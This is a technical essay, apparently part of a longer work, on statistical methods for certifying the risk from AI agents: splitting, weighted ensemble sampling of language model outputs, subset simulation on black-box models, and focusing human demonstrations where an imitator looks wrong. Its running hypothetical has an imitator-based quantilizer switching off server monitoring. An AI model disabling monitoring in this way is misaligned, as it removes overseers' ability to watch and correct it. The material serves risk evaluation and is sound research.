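Splitting runs the original system, keeps the runs that came closest to the event, and starts several new continuations from each. Unlike the cross-entropy method, it doesn't change the distribution that samples come from. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying the risk from AI agents, traces the idea to work by Kahn and Harris in 1951.

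### Multiplying larger probabilities

Choose a score that rises as a run approaches B, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < L_m, where crossing the last one means that B has happened. A run can't cross a threshold without crossing all the lower ones, so

M(B) = P(cross L₁) × P(cross L₂ | crossed L₁) × … × P(cross L_m | crossed L_(m−1)).

If each factor is around a tenth, we can estimate it by ordinary counting:

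1. Start N runs and record the fraction that cross L₁.
2. Save the state of each successful run at the moment it crosses.
3. Start N new runs from saved states picked at random, let chance decide how each continues, and record the fraction that cross L₂.
4. Repeat up to the last threshold, then multiply the fractions.

Suppose M(B) is 1 in a million, and six thresholds divide it into six factors of a tenth. With 1,000 runs per factor, the squared relative error of each factor is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. The squared errors of independent factors nearly add up when they are small, so the total is about 6 × 0.009 = 0.054, which gives a relative error of about 23%. This takes 6,000 runs, most of which start partway through. Plain sampling would need 1/(0.054 × 10⁻⁶), or about 18.5 million runs, for the same error.

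The advantage grows quickly as the event gets rarer. An event with a probability of 1 in a trillion needs twelve thresholds, and 2,000 runs at each would again give a relative error of 23%. That is 24,000 runs in total, while plain simulation would need 18.5 trillion for the same error. But all these figures assume that every saved state at a threshold has the same chance of going on to reach B, which is seldom true.

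### What it takes to continue a run

To use splitting, a tester must be able to save a run partway through and continue it more than once with new randomness, but doesn't need to know how probable any action was. Splitting therefore works on a language model whose provider returns text without probabilities, as long as the model can continue a text it is given. It also avoids the problem that ruled out importance sampling over people's actions, because an engineer can continue a half-written plan, although she may not continue it as she would her own.

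A saved state has to include everything that affects what happens next, as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) specifies for simulators. The text so far is enough for a model that only writes, but if the model is an agent that maintains servers, the tester must also restore the servers.

The thresholds can be fixed in advance or chosen along the way. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015) describe the second approach in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*. It starts with a fixed number of complete runs, records the highest score each one reached, and deletes the worst runs. To replace each deleted run, it copies a better one up to the point where that run passed the deleted runs' level, then simulates the rest afresh. Repeating this raises the lowest score in the group until the remaining runs reach the event. Bréhier and colleagues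 prove that the estimate is unbiased for any choice of score and any number of runs, provided the program handles ties correctly. If every run ties for worst, there is nothing left to copy and the estimate is zero.

Subset simulation, a version of splitting from engineering, makes small random changes to finished samples instead of continuing partial ones, and rejects any change that takes a sample back below the threshold. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) treats subset simulation as splitting under another name. It also notes that little theory covers either version outside the ideal case, where each stage begins with a new independent sample.

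### When the score misses something

The ten-step agent shows how much the score matters. The obvious score is the number of bold steps so far, with a threshold at each of the first eight. With 1,000 runs per threshold, the relative error is about 74%. It would be about 25% if all the saved states at a threshold had the same chance of leading to B, but their chances differ widely. An agent whose first three steps are all bold has a 1 in 5,700 chance of reaching eight. If the third bold step comes at step five, the chance is 1 in 100,000, and if it comes any later, B is impossible. Nearly nine in ten of the runs that reach three bold steps do so after step five.

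Plain sampling would need about 5 million runs to match those 8,000. But importance sampling with the guessed proposal had an error of 4.6% from 1,000 runs. A score that also accounted for the steps left would bring splitting closer to importance sampling. The ideal score is the chance of reaching B from the current state, which is unavailable for the same reason as the ideal proposal.

Splitting helps much less with an event that happens suddenly. For example, a maintenance plan may look routine until a single command stops the monitoring. Suppose that 1 run in 100 reaches the last threshold, and that B then happens in a single step with probability 1 in 10,000. The probability of B is 1 in a million, as before, but with 1,000 runs from the last threshold, there is now about a 9 in 10 chance that none contains B and the estimate is zero.

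Another problem is that copies share their beginnings. In the six-threshold example, the hundred or so runs that reach B descend from only about 30 of the original 1,000, even if survival is purely random. The number is smaller if the score favours some beginnings over others. When an early choice determines the form B takes, those few ancestors may not lead to every form.

The estimate is still unbiased, but as with uneven importance weights, most single estimates are too low. Bréhier and colleagues relate this to what earlier researchers called "apparent bias". In some of their simulations, the confidence intervals from two scores overlapped only after enough repetitions of the algorithm. They recommend comparing the results from several scores.

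That is good advice, but agreement between scores is weak evidence on its own. In the twenty-step example, a score that counts early bold steps would almost always miss the late route, and one that counts late bold steps would miss the early route. Both estimates would be half the true probability, so they would agree, and the tester would discover the mistake only by reading the runs.

### Restarting a language model's unfinished texts

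Splitting suits text because a language model can continue any beginning. Liu and colleagues adapted Weighted Ensemble sampling, a relative of splitting that chemists use to simulate molecules. Their method starts with N empty texts, each with a weight of 1/N. The model extends all of them to a checkpoint, and the program sorts the unfinished texts into bins by how likely they seem to lead to the event. It then gives each occupied bin about the same number of copies.

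Suppose 990 of 1,000 unfinished texts look ordinary and 10 look promising. The next stage has 500 copies of each kind. The ordinary copies have a total weight of 0.99, and the promising ones have a total weight of 0.01. The final estimate is the total weight of the texts in B.

Liu and colleagues prove that this is unbiased for any way of sorting the texts, even a random one, because copying preserves each text's expected weight. If a bin with total weight W receives n copies, each copy comes from a given text of weight w with probability w/W and carries a weight of W/n, so the expected total weight of that text's copies is n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w. The program never empties a bin, so unpromising beginnings keep at least some continuations, whereas ordinary splitting would drop them at the first threshold.

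The sorting does affect the variance. In one test, TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, continued a story about a girl who finds a huge cabinet. B was the event that a classifier rated the continuation as toxic. The researchers first estimated B's probability from about a million plain samples, which gave a reference value of 1.24 in 100,000. They then made 40 estimates with each sorting method, using 14,336 samples per estimate. In the table below, probabilities are in units of 1 in 100,000, and the plain-sampling row is calculated from the reference value.

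| How the unfinished stories were sorted | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates of zero | Efficiency compared with plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sorting (plain sampling) | 1.24 | 2.94 | 84% | 1 |
| At random | 2.14 | 7.00 | 91% | 0.18 |
| By toxicity so far | 1.86 | 4.79 | 6% | 0.38 |
| By the model's internal activity, then by toxicity | 1.29 | 2.00 | 3% | 2.16 |

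Early in a story, the toxicity so far is a poor predictor of whether the story will turn toxic, because the opening words of one that will usually look like any others. The model's internal activity seems to show some signs earlier. Liu and colleagues grouped stories with similar activity up to the eighth checkpoint and used the toxicity score after that.

Even so, the best version only halved the number of samples needed, and another version that used internal activity did no better than plain sampling. Its average looks very accurate partly by luck, since the reference value is based on about 13 toxic stories and has a relative error of 28%. The method's clearest benefit is that it rarely returns zero. The two importance sampling methods in the comparison, one of them from Angell and colleagues, did worse than plain sampling by the same measure of variance.

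They also tested harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples per estimate. For a request about disinformation, which the model answered harmfully 2.6% of the time, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 20% of the true value, while plain sampling's would have been 19%. For a request about illegal goods, which the model answered harmfully 0.25% of the time, the standard deviation was 27%, while plain sampling's would have been 62%. These results come from only five repetitions, but they fit the theory that splitting helps little unless events are rare.

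Weighted Ensemble samples remain useful if the tester later changes the definition of B, because every text still comes from the original model. For example, a tester might search for plans that stop the monitoring service, then realize that muting the alerts should count too. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which made the event about 6.6 times as common. Their best Weighted Ensemble estimate from the old samples was within about 1% of the new reference value, while the two importance sampling methods were about 60% too low.

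*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* also restarts texts, but uses no thresholds. Dorman and colleagues take a finished text, cut it at a random point and let the model rewrite the rest. The new version replaces the old one if it scores higher, or with probability e^(−λd) if it scores lower by d, where λ controls how strongly the search favours high scores. They run the search at ten increasing values of λ, then combine the samples with a method from chemistry that estimates and corrects the distortion at each value. The model's own probabilities cancel out, so they need only the texts.

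The researchers applied splitting to a smaller TinyStories model to look for 100-token passages that are unusually hard to read. With about 400 million generated tokens per method, splitting estimated probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than plain sampling could. Some estimates for the rarest events changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the search, so they say only that those estimates are likely to have the right order of magnitude.

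Many of the hardest passages were barely language. One repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The model gave such passages a fairly high probability even though its training stories contained nothing like them. Dorman and colleagues comment that no human would ever write this. This kind of overestimation would worry someone building a quantilizer, and the search found it without any human demonstrations. A person still had to judge that people wouldn't write the passage, and that judgement is harder to make for a plausible server plan than for "rururu".

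Yang and colleagues found the method's limits by testing it on five events with known probabilities. In each event, GPT-2 Small produced a particular token within a ten-token text. The score was the average log probability the model gave that token as it generated the text, and each estimate used 128,000 texts.

| True probability | Estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,600 | 3% too low |
| 1 in 87,000 | 35% too low |
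| 1 in 560,000 | zero |
| 1 in 8.5 million | zero |
| 1 in 69 million | zero |

The usual check on such searches is whether several chains of texts have settled into the same distribution. Yang and colleagues warn that a search can pass this check without ever finding the event. Chains that have all missed it will still match one another. They used the same values of λ for every event, so tuning λ for each one might have improved the results.

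### Searching over inputs

Splitting can also be used to search for inputs that trigger an event. This is difficult with text because words don't change by small amounts, so a slight edit to an input that nearly triggers the event may remove whatever made it promising. Two groups avoid this by making small changes to numbers instead of words.

Parulekar and Liu apply splitting to the model's internal activations instead of its inputs. They use Wu and Hilton's events, in which a random input makes a chosen token the model's most likely next one. They score the activations just before the model picks a token by how far the chosen token leads or trails its strongest rival, so the event happens when the score reaches zero. At each threshold, they copy the activations that reached it and shift the copies slightly, guided by a distribution fitted to activations from real inputs. This avoids searching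 for an actual input, but it can find activations that no input would produce. They trace some severe underestimates to errors in the fitted distribution.

To compare methods fairly, they needed a measure of error that could cope with estimates of zero. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, their loss is

loss = ∫ from p to p̂ of (t − p)/(t + ε)^α dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when p̂ is zero, and α determines whether the loss penalizes overestimates or underestimates more. A tenfold overestimate and a tenfold underestimate give about the same loss at α = 1.5, but at α = 2 the underestimate's loss is nearly five times the overestimate's.

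The best method depended on α. At α = 1.5, splitting had the lowest loss on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's better extrapolation method on the two-layer model. At α = 2, extrapolation had the lowest loss because it tends to overestimate. A developer who wants to show that M(B) is low enough to be harmless should probably prefer α = 2, since an underestimate could lead to the release of a dangerous system.

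The other group, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), needed no access to the model's workings. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, they used subset simulation to estimate how often a prompt produces an answer of 20,000 tokens or more. They generated each prompt from 200 random numbers, which a fixed formula turned into 40 tokens from a second model's vocabulary. They sent 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers. They then made small changes to the numbers behind those 100 to produce 900 more prompts, rejecting any change that made the answer shorter than the current threshold.

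For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the thresholds rose from 878 tokens to 1,719, then 8,118, and finally 20,000. With 3,700 prompts, the estimated probability was 3.4 in 10,000. If the copies had been independent, the relative error would have been about 17%, and plain sampling would have needed about 100,000 prompts to match it. Because the copies resemble one another, splitting actually saves fewer prompts than this comparison suggests. For GPT-5.4 on its highest setting, 1,900 prompts gave an estimate of 1.3%.

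Answer length works well as a score because it can increase gradually, unlike a yes-or-no event. In 16 of 40 tests on ten open-weight models, the behaviour (a very long or extremely repetitive answer) wasn't rare. At least a tenth of the first 200 prompts triggered it, so Eshra and colleagues simply counted those prompts. In all four comparisons with plain sampling, the average of five subset simulation runs fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they didn't correct for answers of equal length, which can bias the fractions.

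All these probabilities depend on the artificial prompts, and using a different second model to build the prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The results can show which of two models is more prone to runaway answers on the same prompts, but Eshra and colleagues caution against treating them as estimates of how often users would see such answers.

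## How can human demonstrations be concentrated where the imitator looks wrong?

Importance sampling, the cross-entropy method and splitting can all reduce the computation needed to estimate M(B), but estimating H(B) still takes a lot of human time. A direct comparison needs about 30,000 demonstrations, or 5,000 hours of engineers' time, to refute M(B) = 1/10,000. We can't reduce that number by drawing people's actions from a proposal distribution, because people who are told which actions to take no longer show their usual behaviour, and we can't compute the importance weights without H(a|s).

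A tester can, however, choose which situations to give them.

### Changing the contexts and leaving the people alone

Over all contexts, the human probability of B is

H(B) = sum over s of d(s)·H(B|s).

Suppose we draw contexts from a proposal g(s) instead of d(s), and ask a person to act in each one. The natural probability of seeing context s and then action a is d(s)·H(a|s). Under the altered scheme it is g(s)·H(a|s). The importance weight is the ratio of the two, and the unknown H(a|s) cancels:

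w(s) = d(s)·H(a|s) / (g(s)·H(a|s)) = d(s)/g(s).

Every action is still a true draw from H in its context. To estimate H(B), we add up the weights of the demonstrations that fall in B and divide by n. The estimate is unbiased as long as g gives some probability to every context in which people might do B.

*Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020) states the same restriction for human labels, that a tester may bias which items people label but not the labels they give. In practice, d(s) needn't be a formula. A company with a log of a million maintenance requests can treat each request as having a natural probability of one in a million, and sample from the log with whatever probabilities it chooses.

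### The best allocation

The variance of this estimate is

(1/n) · [(sum over s of d(s)²·H(B|s)/g(s)) − H(B)²].

Only the sum depends on g. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is never smaller than (sum over s of d(s)·√H(B|s))², and it reaches that minimum when

g(s) is proportional to d(s)·√H(B|s).

Marchant and Rubinstein derive a more general version, which uses the square root of the expected squared loss in each context. For a yes-or-no event, the expected squared loss is the probability of the event.

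The server example shows why the square root matters. Suppose that 1% of maintenance requests are complaints about false alarms, and that these complaints account for 99% of M's probability for B. M then switches off the monitoring in about 1 in 100 complaints (0.99%) and in about 1 in a million other requests. The table shows how many demonstrations it would take to estimate H(B) to within 10% if M were right about both rates.

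| Share of demonstrations that are complaints | Weight of a complaint | Weight of any other request | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (natural) | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1.1 | 110,000 |
| 50% (best) | 0.02 | 1.98 | 40,000 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 9.9 | 110,000 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 99 | 1,000,000 |

The last row shows the result of sampling contexts in proportion to how much of B they supply, without the square root. This needs exactly as many demonstrations as natural sampling. Hardly any of the demonstrations come from ordinary requests, so a single case of B there would have a weight of 99 and distort the whole estimate. The best allocation gives half the demonstrations to ordinary requests, even though they supply only 1% of the cases.

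A tester can also fix the number of demonstrations in each group of contexts beforehand. If group h makes up a share d_h of natural contexts and people do B there with probability H_h, the estimate is the sum of d_h times the observed share of B in each group. Its variance is the sum of d_h²·H_h·(1 − H_h)/n_h, which is smallest when

n_h is proportional to d_h·√(H_h·(1 − H_h)).

This is Neyman allocation, a standard rule in survey sampling. The factor 1 − H_h is close to 1 for rare events, so the two rules nearly agree, and here both divide the demonstrations about equally.

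Both formulas contain the unknown H, but we can substitute M(B|s), which we can estimate from samples of the imitator. M only affects where we collect human demonstrations, so using it isn't circular. The weights d(s)/g(s) are still exact and the answers still come from people, so an inaccurate M makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. M is better suited to finding overestimates than underestimates, because M(B|s) must be well above the human rate wherever M greatly overestimates the probability of B.

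### About 300 demonstrations instead of 30,000

The tester can refute M without estimating H(B), by showing that people do B less often than M predicts in the contexts where M gives B the highest probability.

The tester could find those contexts by sampling one plan from M for each of the million logged requests. About 100 of the plans would switch off the monitoring, and 99 of those would be responses to complaints about false alarms. The tester should then draw fresh plans for complaints only. In 10,000 such plans, M would switch off the monitoring about 99 times, which is enough to estimate its 0.99% rate with a relative error of about 10%.

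The tester now gives engineers only complaints. If engineers switched off the monitoring as often as M does, 302 demonstrations would have a 5% chance of containing no case. In reality H(B) is 1 in 10 million, so even if every human case came from a complaint, an engineer would do B in only 1 complaint in 100,000. At least 99.7% of the time, therefore, none of the 302 demonstrations will contain B, and the tester will reject M. The demonstrations take 50 hours at ten minutes each.

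Needing so few demonstrations also makes it easier to spread them across many people. If about 120 engineers handle three complaints each, a correlation of 0.1 between plans by the same engineer raises the number of demonstrations needed only to 362.

The hundredfold saving comes from a worked example with made-up numbers, and its size depends on how concentrated M's error is. The next table keeps M(B) at 1 in 10,000 and varies the concentration. Its last column gives the chance that a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does B in the chosen contexts.

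| Where M puts its probability of B | M's chance of B there | Demonstrations to refute M | Quantilizer's chance of B there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% in 1% of contexts | 1 in 101 | 302 | 99% |
| 90% in 10% of contexts | 1 in 1,111 | 3,300 | 9% |
| 50% in 10% of contexts | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 | 5% |
| Evenly spread | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% |

The contexts that need the fewest demonstrations are also the most dangerous. Averaged over all requests, the quantilizer in the first row switches off the monitoring in 1 decision in 100. But it ranks the plans for each request separately. For a complaint, plans that switch off the monitoring make up 0.99 percentage points of the top 1%, so the quantilizer chooses one of them 99% of the time. The version that draws 100 candidates and keeps the best does so 63% of the time, because some batches contain no such plan. A quantilizer with a perfect imitator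 as its base would do so in at most 1 complaint in 1,000.

That is enough to conclude that the imitator in the example is unfit to be a quantilizer's base distribution for complaints about false alarms. The developer could send those complaints to a person, which would reduce the overall chance of B from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

### What the 302 demonstrations leave unknown

The test shows only that people do B less often than M when they handle complaints, not how much less often. By the rule of three, putting a lower limit of 10 on the ratio of M's rate to people's rate for complaints would take about 3,000 demonstrations with no case of B, and a limit of 100 would take about 30,000.

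The test also provides no information about the other 99% of requests. Suppose engineers switch off the monitoring in 1 in 10,000 of these, perhaps while replacing faulty hardware. H(B) would then be about the same as M(B), and the overall ratio r would be close to 1, even though M is badly wrong about when engineers switch it off. To rule this out, the tester would need about 30,000 demonstrations from the other requests, as many as in the original comparison, so concentrating the demonstrations saves effort only on questions about the contexts they are drawn from.

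Not knowing H for the other requests matters less than it seems to, because this quantilizer's chance of doing B depends on M. For those requests the chance is 1 in 10,000 whatever engineers do, which may still be too high. If B does a million units of damage, the expected damage is 100 units per decision, compared with 0.1 for a human. To check whether M's remaining probability of 1 in a million overstates how often engineers do B, the tester would need 3 million demonstrations without a case. Choosing among those requests would help only if the remaining error were concentrated too.

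### Savings when people label items

The nearest evidence on how well this works comes from researchers who used the same mathematics to save on human labels, not demonstrations.

*Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to measure a model's error with few labelled test items. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the tested model's loss on every unlabelled item. The method samples items with probability proportional to their predicted loss, labels them, and reweights the results. On image classifiers, it needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform random sampling on the easier datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

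Their rule uses the expected loss without taking the square root. The two rules agree when a guide can predict each loss exactly, but for a random event such as B, their rule would reproduce the last row of the first table and save nothing. A tester who uses the method should add the square root back.

They also advise against using the tested model as its own surrogate. In one experiment, a classifier trained on 250 images of clothing was a worse guide to its own errors than random choice, apparently because it was confident about some of its mistakes. A random forest, a much simpler model, was the best guide because it made different mistakes. This warning applies only partly to an imitator, because M's overestimates of B show up in M(B|s). Its underestimates don't, just as the classifier's confident mistakes didn't show up in its own predictions.

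A later paper from the same group, *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2022), drops the weights. Its method averages the surrogate's predicted losses over every item, including unlabelled ones. This was more accurate than the weighted method on the paper's image tasks. Checking an imitator this way would mean filling the gaps in the human data with a second model of human behaviour, which might share the imitator's errors.

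Marchant and Rubinstein focus on rare events. In one of their tasks, a program decides whether records from two shops describe the same product, and there are about a thousand non-matching pairs for every match. Their method starts from the program's own scores and updates its choice of pairs after each batch of labels. For a standard accuracy measure, random choice and stratified sampling with labels allocated in proportion to group size both gave a mean squared error at least ten times as large as their method's. Their method was best or tied for best on six of seven datasets. Where the program's scores were already accurate, a fixed allocation did about as well as an adaptive one, which is encouraging for a tester who wants to settle the whole plan in advance.

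Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use a model in two ways: to choose which people to ask, and to predict the answers of the rest. Let f(s) be the prediction and π(s) the chance of asking about item s. For each item they take

f(s) + (true answer − f(s))/π(s) if they asked, and f(s) if they didn't,

and average over all items. The corrections make the result unbiased however bad the model is. The best π(s) is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of f, which is the same rule again. Since a model may be wrongly confident, they mix it with a uniform rule, and by default give the uniform rule half the weight when the model is learning as it goes.

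Their savings look larger than they would be for B. In a survey about Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election, the method needed over 85% fewer answers than a plain random sample, but only about 25% fewer than a random sample combined with the same model's predictions. Most of the saving therefore came from the predictions. Choosing whom to ask mattered more in a study of census data on age and income, where it saved over 60%.

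Predictions reduce the variance very little when the event is rare. Even with a perfect guide, we would know only that an engineer will do B in 1 complaint in 100, not which one. In the server example, subtracting the exact value of H(B|s) from every observation would remove only about 1% of the variance. Nearly all the variance reduction has to come from choosing the contexts in which to collect demonstrations.

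### The crowdsourcing study

The largest saving with paid human raters comes from *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures how well short descriptions, such as "lizard", explain what makes individual neurons in an image model respond. Each description's score is the correlation, across a large set of images, between the neuron's activity and the presence of the described thing. The activity is easy to compute, but people have to say whether the thing is there. Most of the things are rare, so a small random sample of images may contain none of them.

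They therefore used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to estimate which images contained each thing. They multiplied this estimate by the neuron's activity, both measured relative to their averages, and chose images in proportion to the product's absolute value. They added a small constant so that every image could be chosen. They then reweighted the raters' answers and used them in place of SigLIP's estimates.

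This method matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about one-thirtieth as many labels, both in simulations and in a small trial on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. In the trial, nine people rated each of 300 images per neuron, for five neurons with clear descriptions. About 13% of the ratings were wrong, and a better way of combining them reduced the number needed by another factor of about five. The researchers estimate that the two methods together cut the cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720.

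The study is good evidence that an unreliable, low-compute model can direct people's effort to the right places. The 30-fold figure depends on the task, and its closeness to the 25-fold saving in the first table is a coincidence.

### How a demonstration differs from a label

Even the best allocation of demonstrations leaves some variance, because an engineer's plan is a draw from many possible plans and stays random however well we know the context. In the server example, a 10% error takes at least 40,000 demonstrations even if M is a perfect guide. Labelling pictures is different, because a lizard is either in the picture or not. A good enough guide removes nearly all the uncertainty about the label, and in theory the best allocation then has no variance.

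Repeated demonstrations also serve a different purpose from repeated image labels, which are collected to correct raters' mistakes. When nine engineers answer the same complaint, each plan is a separate observation of H, so there are no mistakes to correct, and a majority vote would remove the rare action that the tester is looking for. Several people can vote on whether a finished plan belongs to B, which is the only thing that needs a label.

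Demonstrations take longer too. Oikarinen and colleagues paid 0.4 cents for each rating, while a plan takes ten minutes of a trained engineer's time. The tester must also make sure that the engineer wrote it. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) considers labellers who have an AI assistant and whose effort nobody can observe, and designs payments and audits together with the choice of items. The risk is worse for demonstrations. If engineers let a language model draft their plans, the tester would be comparing one imitator with another, and if the assistant happened to be M, the test would always tend to pass it. (Even an engineer who works alone may act differently when the tester has picked the situation.)

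### Newer tests of where to spend human effort

How much a tester gains depends on whether the errors cluster. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out when to pay for an expensive rating, such as a person's, instead of relying on a cheap automatic one. Under their best policy, the probability of buying the expensive rating is again proportional to the square root of the automatic rating's expected squared error, up to a threshold above which the policy always buys it. If the automatic rater is equally unreliable everywhere, this policy chooses uniformly at random. The last row of the second table shows the corresponding case for an imitator.

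Two studies from 2026 show that the practical gains are often modest. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) estimated how many exam-style questions a language model gets right. They had a smaller model answer each question ten times, grouped the questions by how much its answers varied, and labelled more questions from the groups where it seemed less consistent. Across four benchmarks, this method needed 15% to 28% fewer labels than choosing questions at random.

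An earlier attempt to weight questions individually, as in active testing, did no better than random choice. When the smaller model's uncertainty about a question was low and the larger model's was not, the question was unlikely to be selected and had a very large weight. Grouping avoids this because every question in a group has the same weight. But part of the stability comes from a cautious allocation rule, which adds 0.75 to a term that is never above 0.5, so no question can be more than 1.67 times as likely to be labeled as any other. By contrast, the best allocation in the server example makes a complaint 99 times as likely to be chosen as another request.

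Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, separated the benefit of grouping from the benefit of unequal allocation. They used existing human judgements, revealing them only when a method selected the corresponding answers. In one set, people had judged whether the cited evidence supported answers from 19 question-answering systems. Each system had 1,000 answers, and each method could see 250 judgements. Sorting answers into ten groups by automatic score and sampling each group in proportion to its size substantially reduced the error. For most systems, the mean squared error without the groups was about 1.5 to 3 times as large.

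Moving labels towards groups where the scores implied more uncertainty was riskier. It reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, by as much as 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% in the worst case. In that case, the automatic scores implied near certainty that the evidence supported the answers in the top group, so the rule cut that group's labels from 25 to 5. People agreed with the scores only 77% of the time.

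Proportional sampling within groups would hardly help with B, because it removes only the variance between groups, which is about 1% of the total in the server example. Liu, Zou and colleagues recommend starting with it, which is sensible for outcomes as common as theirs, but Marchant and Rubinstein found it far less effective than biased sampling when matches were rare. To save many demonstrations on a rare event, the tester has to allocate them out of proportion to group size, and so has to accept the risk that the guide is confidently wrong.

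## When can the choice of where to look be trusted?

In the server example, the tester used the imitator's own plans to decide which requests to give engineers. Whether that is safe depends on which way M is wrong.

### Errors that show in the imitator's output

If M gives B too much probability in some context, anyone who samples M there often enough will see B. The tester doesn't have to trust M's self-reports, because the quantilizer chooses from the same distribution the tester samples. Given enough samples, the tester can miss the excess probability only by failing to recognize B or by never sampling M in the contexts where the excess occurs.

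Suppose M switches off the monitoring whenever a request mentions a new version of the operating system, and 1 request in 10 million does. A log of a million past requests has a 90% chance of containing none. The error does little harm while such requests stay rare, since it causes B in only 1 decision in 10 million. But such requests could become common within a day if the company installs the new version, and an outsider who can submit requests could write them on purpose.

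If engineers do B in contexts where M never does, a plan that picks contexts by M(B|s) never presents those contexts to the engineers. The estimate of H(B) then comes out too low, and the tester may reject an imitator whose overall rate of B is about right. For a quantilizer, though, underestimating H(B) is still less harmful than overestimating it.

### Christiano's million bad days

In *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano poses a harder version of the problem. A predictor imitates a person's answers to 100,000 questions a day, and the person has time to answer one of them. A day is bad if any of the predictions is unacceptable. Christiano asks how few bad days we can guarantee if we use the predictor to choose which question the person answers.

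He measures errors by log loss in bits (logarithms to base 2) and assumes that some good-enough predictor exists. A day goes well if the actual predictor's expected loss, over all that day's questions, is within 1 bit of the good-enough predictor's. Over any sequence of answers, the actual predictor's total loss is at most 10 bits higher than the good-enough predictor's.

Choosing the question at random wastes nearly all of the person's time. On a bad day the excess loss is at least 1 bit in total, but a random question reveals only 1/100,000 of that on average. There can therefore be 10 × 100,000 = 1 million bad days, or about 2,700 years of them.

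Christiano doubts that any strategy can guarantee fewer than about 1,000. He conjectures a lower bound equal to the smaller of 2^R and N, where R is the 10 bits (so 2^R is 1,024) and N is the number of questions. In his worst case, many models of the person are equally plausible and each makes exactly one odd prediction, so an answer may rule out only one model.

He would be very happy with a bound of 2^R, or with any bound that doesn't grow with N. In the version that interests him most, N is enormous because people split questions into smaller ones. To estimate how many 100-bit primes there are, someone might ask how many start with 0 and how many start with 1, then split each of those questions by the next bit, and so on. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits, and an absurd answer for one of them could spoil the total.

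The problem is much easier if the predictor keeps an explicit list of hypotheses. If at least a thousandth of them are good enough, known techniques guarantee at most 1,000 bad days. Each day we ask the person the question on which the hypotheses disagree most. In the simplest case, a thousand equally weighted hypotheses each give a definite answer and one of them is always right. Each answer to a disputed question eliminates at least one hypothesis, so disputes can last at most 999 days. If the disputed questions always split the list in half, ten answers are enough. Cohen and colleagues describe an imitator that asks for help, and it also needs such a list.

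A trained neural network comes with no guarantee that it will choose the right places to look. Christiano considers using the predictor to generate questions that it will answer badly. If it does answer them badly, it learns a lot from the answers of the person it imitates. If it answers them well but would have answered some other question badly, then it mispredicted where it would fail. Correcting that error is also progress, though possibly exponentially slower.

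Deciding what counts as a bad answer is hard, because it depends on how much worse the predictor does than the good-enough predictor, which nobody has. A high loss alone doesn't show that the predictor is wrong. If an engineer picks at random among 100 equally good ways to restart a service, even a perfect imitator has a loss of log 100, or 4.6 nats. M's exaggeration of B adds only about 0.01 nats to its loss on complaints about false alarms, so a search for high loss would find harmless variety long before it found B.

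Christiano also wants a method that works when the errors are adversarial, meaning as bad as if an opponent had placed them. An opponent who could make M give bad plans for certain requests could also make M answer falsely when asked which requests it handles badly. Sampling M's plans avoids this problem because the tester relies on M's behavior rather than its predictions about itself. But the tester had a particular event to look for, while in Christiano's problem the unacceptable answer can be of any kind.

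### How rough a guess can be

A tester may have only a rough idea of where the danger lies. Jessica Taylor, who proposed quantilizers, found a way to express how useful such an idea is, and Carey described it in *Online Learning 2*.

A learner has to choose one of K policies. It can first try them out in a phase where catastrophes do no harm, because they happen in simulation or because overseers only read the proposed actions. A policy earns a reward of at most b on each input, minus its risk of catastrophe divided by a tiny tolerance τ. The learner wants a policy within ε of the best one, with confidence 1 − δ. If it draws inputs at their natural frequency, the number of trials it needs is proportional to

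K · (b + 1/τ)² · ln(1/δ)/ε².

The 1/τ term is huge because a single catastrophe can cause a loss that large, and the learner has to see enough inputs to find the rare ones.

For each policy there is a true risk distribution g*, which gives the inputs on which catastrophes happen in their correct proportions. It is the same thing as the ideal proposal in importance sampling. The learner doesn't know g* but has a guess, g. The key assumption is that for some constant a, every policy and every input x,

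g(x) ≥ g*(x)/a.

The guess may waste most of its probability on harmless inputs, but it can't neglect any dangerous one by more than a factor of a. The learner draws inputs from g, reweights each penalty by the natural frequency of the input divided by g(x), and caps the result at a·(b + ε). The number of trials is now proportional to

K · (b + a·(b + ε))² · ln(1/δ)/ε²,

and τ has disappeared. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, τ = 1 in a million and a = 10, the squared term falls from about 10¹² to 144.

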